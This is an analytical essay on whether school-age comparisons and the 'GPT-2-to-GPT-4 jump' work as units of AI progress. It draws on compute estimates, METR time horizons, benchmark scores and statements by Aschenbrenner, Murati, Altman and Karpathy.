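In GPT-3's best-known sample, Brown and colleagues told the model that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, then asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles". The team wrote one worked example, had GPT-3 complete five others in a single sitting, and kept them all, so comparing these with the best of ten GPT-2 samples understates the improvement. The sample is weak evidence that GPT-3 was at an elementary schooler's level, though,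 because three- and four-year-olds can also learn a new word from very little exposure.

For GPT-4, Aschenbrenner points to complicated code, competition math and exam results. GPT-4 is the only model in his comparison that he can measure against real students who took the same tests, though the student level it matches still depends on the test. The economist Bryan Caplan gave GPT-3.5 a D on his college midterm and bet that no AI would earn an A before 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A, and its mark would have been among the best in the class.

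GPT-4's results on two tests built from high-school math contests differ even more. On the MATH benchmark, it scored 42.5% before its release, slightly more than the roughly 40% scored by a computer science PhD student who did not especially like math. On the AMC 10 contest, it beat only about a tenth of the students who entered. Those students had chosen to enter, so they were probably better at math than average, but no single school level fits both results.

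### Other people's ladders

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made her own comparison at Dartmouth College in June 2024, the month Aschenbrenner published his. Digital Trends quotes her as saying that systems like GPT-3 were "maybe toddler-level intelligence" and that GPT-4 was more like a smart high schooler. She expected PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" within a couple of years. When her interviewer asked for a date, she said a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), the college's report of the talk, includes the PhD forecast but not the comparisons for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

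Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the models to more advanced students when he launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports him saying that GPT-3 felt like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like a PhD-level expert. He repeated the comparison in the launch video and, according to a transcript on Coconote, said that GPT-3 had "flashes of brilliance, lots of annoyance".

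When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, described the improvement informally rather than by school level. In notes quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), he recalled a hackathon whose participants had tried to find prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but clear-cut examples were hard to find. GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and he felt that he was back at the same hackathon. *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (TBPN Digest, 2025), a summary of a technology talk show, describes the earlier versions in the same informal way. The last column of the table therefore uses that summary for the models up to GPT-3.5 and Karpathy's notes for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

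| Model | Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | Murati (June 2024) | Altman (August 2025) | TBPN Digest and Karpathy (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | | | | barely coherent |
| GPT-2 | preschooler | | | "confused toy" |
| GPT-3 | elementary schooler | toddler | high school student | genuinely capable |
| GPT-3.5 | | | | led to ChatGPT's success |
| GPT-4 | smart high schooler | smart high schooler | college student | hard to tell from GPT-3.5 |
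| GPT-4.5 | | | | "a little bit better" at everything |
| GPT-5 | | PhD level for specific tasks (a forecast) | PhD-level expert | |

The three school comparisons disagree most about GPT-3, which ranges from a toddler (Murati) to a high school student (Altman). Murati places GPT-3 below where Aschenbrenner places GPT-2. Altman may have had a later model in mind, since he was talking about the period when people began to get value out of the technology, whereas Aschenbrenner specifies that he means "clunky old GPT-3", not GPT-3.5. Altman also had a new product, GPT-5, to place at the PhD level, which made a college student the natural level for GPT-4.

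Karpathy was comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, a step that the school ladders leave out. This helps explain why his account seems to contradict the others, since a smart high schooler should be easy to tell from a younger child. Dominik Lukes, quoted in *On GPT-4.5* (Mowshowitz, 2025), says he had long thought the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was much smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. *On GPT-4.5* also quotes a figure that helps explain this impression. When people compared answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they preferred GPT-4's only about 70% of the time. Many everyday requests are easy enough for both models, so the difference shows mainly on hard ones. One commenter on the article remembers easily finding puzzles that GPT-3.5 failed and GPT-4 solved when he looked for them.

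### Whether the rungs are evenly spaced

Aschenbrenner treats preschool, elementary school and high school as if they were evenly spaced points on a scale. He says that AI is progressing at about three times the pace of child development. If the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 equaled about 12 years of growing up, a second jump of the same size would take a 16-year-old to 28, roughly the age of someone finishing a PhD.

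School levels rank the models but don't measure the gaps between them. If we assign each level a typical age (2 for a toddler, 8 for an elementary schooler, 16 for a high schooler and 20 for a college student), the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 4 years in Altman's comparison, 8 in Aschenbrenner's and 14 in Murati's. A year of age also isn't a fixed amount of learning, since children gain far more on reading tests in a year at six than at sixteen.

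We can also check whether Aschenbrenner's school-age comparisons match his compute figures. Suppose that GPT-2 is 4 years old and GPT-4 is 16. Effective compute grew by about 1.9 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and by 2.8 to 3.8 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, since he places the gains from better methods after GPT-3. An elementary schooler, his comparison for GPT-3, can be anywhere from about 6 to 11.

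| GPT-3's age | Years gained per OOM, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Years gained per OOM, GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 | 2.6 to 3.6 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| 11 | 3.7 | 1.3 to 1.8 |

If GPT-3 is matched to an 8-year-old, Aschenbrenner's comparison of the models with children and students looks like good evidence that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same growth in ability. If GPT-3 is matched to a 6-year-old, the growth speeds up, and if it is matched to an 11-year-old, the growth slows down. His description of GPT-3 fits all three ages, so the comparison can't support the claim that equal increases in compute bring equal increases in ability.

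In later models, the levels no longer track compute. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI relied on new post-training techniques that can match the performance of a model with about ten times as much pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Karpathy thought GPT-4.5 was only a little better than its predecessor, while Altman called GPT-5 an expert. OpenAI had previously treated each whole version number as a 100-fold increase in compute, according to a remark quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

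*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an essay written before GPT-4, rejects the comparison with growing up, arguing that larger models mostly "de-noise" abilities that small ones already had, making them more reliable without adding new ones. The unicorn story fits this view, since GPT-2 could produce it once in ten tries and a larger model could nearly every time. The small models in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast also succeeded occasionally. But the view is hard to apply to METR's longer tasks, none of which GPT-3 completed.

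### Uneven ability

On a good attempt, GPT-2 could write a paragraph about the causes of the Civil War. No preschooler can do that, and most can't read. A version half GPT-2's size beat adults at predicting the next word of a text, but GPT-2 couldn't produce a sensible list of animals. These abilities might average out near a preschooler's, but no child has that combination.

GPT-4 also failed at some tasks that children can do. When users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", versions of GPT-4 often answered two, while a seven-year-old who can spell the word will count three. The model makes this mistake because it receives text as tokens rather than separate letters, but the same mistake would be worrying in a high schooler.

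Memory is a more important difference. A child who learns a new word on Monday can use it on Friday. GPT-3 and GPT-4 can use a made-up word after one definition, but only while that definition is in their input. Using the models doesn't change their parameters, so they can't use the word in a later conversation unless the user or added software supplies the definition again.

Comparing GPT-4 to a student at a particular school level hides this unevenness because children's skills mostly develop together. We can safely guess that a smart high schooler can count letters, remember yesterday's lesson and learn a summer job in a few weeks. We can't safely guess any of this about GPT-4, even though it passes the exams that would justify those guesses for a person.

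### The objections

Critics of Aschenbrenner's essay object mainly that its comparisons ignore the ability to learn. A preschooler can learn to use tools, deal with other children and eventually do research, while GPT-2 could not plan or carry out any learning of its own. Aschenbrenner could answer that he is comparing only what each can do at one moment, but his series of comparisons ends with an AI that works as a researcher and learns from experience. The critics argue that he starts by comparing a child's current skills and ends by comparing an adult's general intelligence, so the comparisons don't all measure the same thing.

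Aschenbrenner concedes part of this. He writes that models lack long-term memory and compares GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago. Such a person is of little use on the first day but quite useful after a month, and GPT-4 could not build up that month of experience.

The critics also object to his explanation of GPT-4's failures. He says that its raw intelligence is "(mostly) there" and that most of its limitations come from being "hobbled". If so, "smart high schooler" describes an improved GPT-4 that nobody had built. It is also hard to say what evidence could lower his rating of the model, because he can blame any failure on hobbling. METR's comparison of GPT-4 versions confirms that hobbling is real, but an experiment like that can show that a weakness was fixable only after someone has fixed it.

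The upper levels have another problem, because most children go through preschool and high school but few adults earn a PhD. A person with a PhD in chemistry knows far more chemistry than a high schooler, yet may be no quicker at learning something new. A columnist in The Dartmouth (2024), the college's student newspaper, wished that the interviewer at Murati's talk had asked what "PhD-level intelligence" means. Murati had limited her claim to specific tasks, which makes it easier to test, but a model that performs at that level on those tasks could still fail at things every PhD student can do.

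### The case for the ladder

Almost everyone who uses these models started after the largest changes had happened. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 with GPT-3.5, and by August 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, according to Coconote's transcript. Few of them had ever tried GPT-2. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Karpathy found subtle, was the first change between models that most of them could notice, and judging by it alone they would badly underestimate the distance from GPT-2. The comparison "preschooler to high schooler" gives a general reader a sense of that distance, which "4.5 to 6 OOMs" or a table of benchmark scores would not.

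Murati and Altman, like Aschenbrenner, put every model above the one before it, and scores on shared tests also show that the change from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was large. The ladder is therefore a fair description of how much more the models could do, as long as nobody uses the distance between its levels to calculate anything.

Models' answers to the same questions can show this change without school levels. *GPT-1 was a comedic genius* reports that OpenAI put the same 14 questions to every model from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Asked for a limerick about a dog, GPT-1 produced three unrhymed sentences about a woman who didn't want to lie to someone. Readers can compare such answers themselves, and the comparison doesn't imply that the versions are equally far apart.

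## Whether the jump can serve as a unit of progress

Aschenbrenner uses the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as a unit when he forecasts "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized qualitative jump". OpenAI's version numbers also suggest a unit of progress, since the company named one model GPT-4.5 to show how far it had advanced from GPT-4.

A unit of AI progress would need to stand for a fixed amount of input, such as a set increase in compute, and a fixed amount of output, such as a set gain in ability. Half a unit would have to represent the same amount of progress near GPT-2 as near GPT-4, and the unit's size could not depend on which measure someone used. A kilometre works as a unit because everyone agrees on its length, its two halves are equal, and a tape measure and an odometer give the same result.

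### How much compute one jump takes

Physical compute comes closest to a fixed input. The central estimates put GPT-4 at about 5,000 times GPT-2, or 3.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with a plausible range of about 1,200 to 21,000 times. In an OpenAI video about training GPT-4.5, which Lockwood quotes, a speaker said that the company treated each major version number as "a 100x increment". The two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would then make 10,000x, or 4 OOMs.

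GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was an early test of the convention. Half of a 100x step, measured in orders of magnitude, is 10x. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the video that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump", and Karpathy said the model had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, in the notes that Willison quotes. OpenAI has not confirmed a number. It declined to give the model's size or computing resources, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). The newsletter article *GPT-4.5: "Not a frontier model"?* also estimates about 10x, by guessing at five times the parameters and twice the text, but says no released figures support this.

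Even if 10x is right, it is unclear what OpenAI was counting. When the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked OpenAI's Mark Chen why GPT-4.5 wasn't called GPT-5, Chen answered that OpenAI can predict the results of an order of magnitude more compute and of "efficiency improvements", and that the model matched what a 4.5 should be. His answer mixes physical compute with better methods. Suppose GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's physical compute, which is half a version number, and two years of better methods at 3x a year. Its effective compute would then be 90 times GPT-4's, which is nearly a whole version number.

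GPT-5 broke the link between version number and compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, calculates that a GPT-5 on the old trend would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, about 50 times GPT-4's estimated total. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4, then GPT-5 was less than 1 OOM above GPT-4, not the 2 OOMs that the convention required. GPT-5 still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

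Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build a model called GPT-5. If so, OpenAI chose the number partly based on the training run's results. A version number chosen that way isn't an independent measure of the compute used to train the model.

The meaning of "training compute" has also become less clear. Epoch AI's comparison covers only each model's final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total research spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may have taken more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less. Developers can also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total depends on the definition used, and including it could change the figure several-fold. GPT-2 didn't have this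 ambiguity because it learned from web pages that people had written.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 included 3.5 to 4 OOMs of physical compute and 1 to 2 of algorithmic efficiency. For the four years after GPT-4, he forecasts a different mix, with 2 to 3 OOMs of physical compute and 1 to 3 of efficiency. The totals overlap, so he can call it a second jump of the same size, but only if an OOM of efficiency is equivalent to an OOM of physical compute. That may not hold at every scale, because some methods save more compute in larger runs and others save less.

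### The two halves of the jump

GPT-3 divides the jump into two nearly equal parts, if one counts only physical compute. Little else about the parts is equal.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between announcements | 15 months | 34 months |
| Physical compute | about 75x (1.9 OOMs) | about 67x (1.8 OOMs) |
| Algorithmic efficiency, on Aschenbrenner's estimate | almost none | 10x to 100x |
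| Post-training | none | RLHF |
| Time horizon, METR's original scale | 3.7x | 36x |
| Time horizon, with GPT-4's revised value | 3.7x | 24x |

OpenAI could make the first part of the jump quickly because GPT-2 had used so little of the computing power already available, while GPT-4 required a new and much bigger cluster. A developer can make a quick gain from unused computing power like this only once. Growth in physical compute slowed from about 1.5 orders of magnitude per year to about 0.6, so a forecast in jumps per year depends on which of these rates it extrapolates.

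On the original scale, the time horizon doubled with each tenfold increase in physical compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and grew sevenfold with each one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The difference is smaller for effective compute, which also counts efficiency gains. If all of those gains came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, as Aschenbrenner assumes, the time horizon grew 2.6x to 3.6x with each tenfold increase in effective compute over that period, compared with 2x from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-4's post-training probably explains some of the remaining difference.

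How much of the jump had happened by GPT-3 therefore depends on the measure. The next table gives the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as a share of the whole jump, measured in OOMs for compute and horizons. For HellaSwag, the table uses a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 in place of GPT-2.

| Measure | Share of the jump complete at GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag, in percentage points | 57% |
| Physical compute | 51% |
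| HellaSwag, in log-odds | 38% |
| Effective compute | 33% to 40% |
| Time horizon, revised value for GPT-4 | 29% |
| Time horizon, original scale | 27% |

The two HellaSwag rows come from the same scores. The percentages are all approximate, but better data would not make them agree, because they measure different things. A claim that a model is "half a jump" beyond GPT-4 could refer to any of these measures.

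### How far horizons have grown since GPT-4

METR's time horizons are the best available way to look for a second jump of the same size because, unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, they cover GPT-2, GPT-4 and later models on roughly the same scale. GPT-4's horizon on the revised scale is 3.5 minutes. METR gives 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is about 205x longer, or 2.3 orders of magnitude, after 35 months. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon grew 135x on the original scale, or 88x with GPT-4's revised value, over 49 months.

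The two GPT-4 values come from different sets of tasks, and the date the second jump finished depends on the value chosen. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, on both sets.

| Scale | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 135x | 54x |
| Revised tasks from GPT-4 on | 88x | 91x |

Counted in OOMs, Opus 4.5 had covered about four-fifths of a second jump on the original tasks and all of it on the revised ones. METR later corrected a statistical error, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That could bring the 91x down to 73x and leave Opus 4.5 just short. These differences come from changes in measurement, since the models are the same in every case.

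The 205x figure for Opus 4.6 is similarly uncertain. The model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in METR's collection, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about the curve. METR tried several reasonable alternatives. The last column below keeps GPT-4 fixed at 3.5 minutes.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's horizon | Increase over GPT-4 |
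|---|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min | 205x |
| Counting every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours | 175x to 185x |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | about 8.4 hours | 144x |
| The alternative curves that lower it most | about 7.8 hours | 134x |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | 123x |

The correction for errors in task lengths matters because people's times vary widely, and the longest tasks in any noisy collection are probably shorter than they look. METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60% for these errors, so the 30% behind the table's 8.4 hours is a rough central guess. The curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's formula gives those failures so much weight that they flatten the whole curve. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task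 under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results.

The private-task result could suggest that Anthropic trained the model on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR it had not. Nearly all the difference comes from a handful of machine learning research problems. Opus 4.5 never solved one of them, and Opus 4.6 solved it every time. METR suspects that the new model is simply good at optimization problems. A few tasks of one kind can therefore move the top of the scale by 40%.

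All five results exceed the 88x from GPT-2 to the revised GPT-4, and all but the last match or exceed the original 135x. But METR's intervals for a single model often extend a factor of 2 in either direction. With that much uncertainty at each end of the comparison, 205x could be anything from about 80x to 550x, and the interval for the first jump is nearly as wide. The data support only the conclusion that the growth in horizons since GPT-4 is at least comparable to the growth before it and probably larger.

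Small fractions of a jump are even harder to detect. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post, points out that METR's horizon intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable. An interval that extends a factor of 2 in each direction is 0.6 OOMs wide, nearly a third of the whole jump on the revised scale. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors says that many people overstate how precise the horizons are and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

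A horizon 200 times longer also does not make a model 200 times as able. METR's tasks are self-contained problems that a program can score. METR warns that the models it tests do worse when people judge the work as a whole, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model could complete a second jump on these tasks but fall well short of one in other work, such as work that depends on months of dealing with the same colleagues.

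### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers have achieved growth since GPT-4 differently than they did before it. According to Epoch AI, until 2024 most language models took about 100 times as much compute to pretrain as to post-train. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to put far more compute into post-training, mainly reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems after long written reasoning. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost very little because the starting amount was small.

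Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. A developer might spend $200 million on pretraining a model of GPT-4.5's size and $2 million on post-training it. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance. The exact ratio varies from test to test, but in this example the total falls from $202 million to $22 million, which anyone measuring progress by training compute would count as a ninefold decrease.

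Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training techniques to GPT-4.5 because they take many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and because OpenAI was short of time, as Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI saw it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer. OpenAI chose how much compute to put into GPT-5 on commercial grounds, based on where compute would bring the fastest return.

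OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes larger pretraining runs and reasoning as separate "axes of intelligence", and its test scores let us compare the two. It gives results for GPT-4o, an earlier model; GPT-4.5, which had a larger pretraining run and answers without reasoning first; and o3-mini, a small model that does reason first.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
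| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Paid freelance programming (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Knowledge questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

Reasoning raised scores by 78 points on contest mathematics but not at all on the knowledge questions, where the larger GPT-4.5 did best. By early 2025, reasoning models were therefore far ahead of GPT-4.5 if mathematics defines the unit of progress, but had hardly advanced if broad knowledge defines it. The pretraining jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 brought more even gains, because a larger base model does better on most subjects at once. This is one reason people could talk about a single jump.

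Whether GPT-4.5 was worth half a version number is also disputed. Karpathy found it slightly better at everything but could not point to dramatic examples. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, estimated how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute from eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released all eight within eight months, so their methods were similar. When tmychow extended the trend from GPT-4 to ten times the compute, GPT-4.5's scores fell on it or slightly above it. Both findings can be true because a benchmark can register a gain that users hardly notice, and OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's only 57% to 63% of the time. But if tmychow's extrapolation counts compute alone, the match is partly luck, because GPT-4.5 also had about two years of better methods, which should have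 lifted its scores further above the trend.

The period when reinforcement learning used little compute could not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing this kind of compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training means doubling the whole compute budget, so the same improvement takes far more additional compute than it did at first. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A second jump made while reinforcement learning used little compute is a poor guide to how much compute a third would need.

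Reasoning also shifts some of the computing from training to each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this extra computing has been the main source of recent gains. GPT-2 and GPT-4 answered directly unless a user prompted them otherwise, so the computing used per answer mattered little when comparing them. For models like Opus 4.6, two developers could report the same training compute and the same horizon while one's model used far more computing to complete each task.

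Anthropic hasn't published training figures for Opus 4.6, so nobody outside the company can check how its compute compares with GPT-4's. The 205-fold increase in horizon therefore can't show whether a jump in ability now takes more or less compute than it did in 2022.

### Converting compute into human ability

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a self-described speculative post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tries to convert effective compute into capability, as a unit of progress would require. It suggests that for models about as good as top human professionals, each tenfold increase in effective compute allows three times as many copies to run at once, makes each copy 1.25 times faster, and improves each copy's professional skill by about 1.2 standard deviations.

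A standard deviation measures how spread out people's abilities are. On a bell curve, moving up one standard deviation takes someone from the middle to the 84th percentile, and moving up two takes them to the 98th. Another version of the rule uses rank, so an OOM would take a model from the 2,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best. The post prefers standard deviations overall but says they overestimate the rate of progress near the top of the human range.

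The estimate comes partly from comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Redwood Research converted their exam percentiles into standard deviations and found differences of 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE. It guessed that the two models were 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute apart, which gives roughly 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude, "with big error bars".

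Other exams would have widened those bars. On the bar exam, OpenAI put the two models at the 10th and 90th percentiles, which are 2.6 standard deviations apart. On AP English Literature they got the same grade, so the difference is zero. The conversion also differs outside language. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the post estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM from the rise in playing strength during a single training run.

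The best evidence for a common unit is that reinforcement learning seems to give a similar figure. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each beat the one before by about 1 standard deviation in programming contests and on AIME. OpenAI said that o3 took ten times the compute of o1, and the earlier step was probably of similar size, according to the post. If an OOM of either kind of scaling brings about 1 standard deviation, the two might share a scale. But reinforcement learning started from a tiny base. Going from $2 million to $20 million is the same step in OOMs as going from $200 million to $2 billion, and costs a hundredth as much.

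The rule doesn't work as far back as GPT-2. At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, the 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 come to 5.4 to 7.2 standard deviations. If GPT-4 was 1.3 standard deviations above the average on the bar exam, as its reported 90th percentile implies, GPT-2 would be 4 to 6 below it. On a bell curve, between one person in 50,000 and one in 500 million scores that low. No exam has enough candidates to define such a level, and a model guessing at random would score above it on the multiple-choice half. Redwood Research doesn't extend the rule this far, and it claims the rank version only for the top quarter or so of human ability. The human range can measure part of the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but most of the jump from GPT-2 took place below that range.

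### The case for using the jump anyway

People still find the jump useful, with good reason when they are measuring physical compute. Epoch AI's 2024 report on whether scaling could continue to 2030 compared the gap in compute between GPT-4 and future training runs with the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Here the jump is a ratio of FLOP. It does not measure exam scores or time horizons, it can be divided into equal steps, and an engineer can calculate how many chips it would require.

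If a jump means 10,000x the compute, following OpenAI's convention, a run one jump beyond GPT-4 would take 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 at 40% of its peak speed does about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 61 million of them. If a jump instead means the actual compute ratio between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the plausible range of 1,200x to 21,000x gives 7 million to 130 million chips. Fixing the number at 10,000x would remove this 17-fold spread, just as James Watt's fixed value for horsepower removed the variation between actual horses.

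A fixed definition would also have prevented confusion over dates. Epoch AI says the compute of the largest training runs has been growing about 5x a year, and at that pace a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years. At Aschenbrenner's long-run rate of 0.5 OOMs a year, it takes eight. He expects the second jump to take only four years because he measures it in effective compute, and he adds unhobbling on top. Readers who take "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized jump" to mean an equal increase in physical compute would expect it several years later than he does. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the 2.5 years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute. That is less than half an OOM, while even the slower of the two rates implies 1.25.

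There is a weaker case for using the jump as a unit of loss. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, and under Kaplan's power law every 100x increase in compute cuts loss by the same 21%. If a developer keeps its methods and training text fixed, a new version number then means a predictable drop in loss. OpenAI's video on GPT-4.5 includes the claim that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways", and Lockwood comments that common sense and nuance have no straightforward relationship with loss. Forecasting a model's abilities from its loss would require such a relationship, which OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss didn't provide.

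OpenAI no longer keeps its methods fixed either. The speakers in the video said that the company was short of compute through GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 on it was partly short of data instead and would have to find ways for models to learn more from the same text. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's announcement that GPT-4.5 would be the last model OpenAI built only by scaling up pretraining. The 100x convention described a period when OpenAI produced each new model by scaling up the same method.
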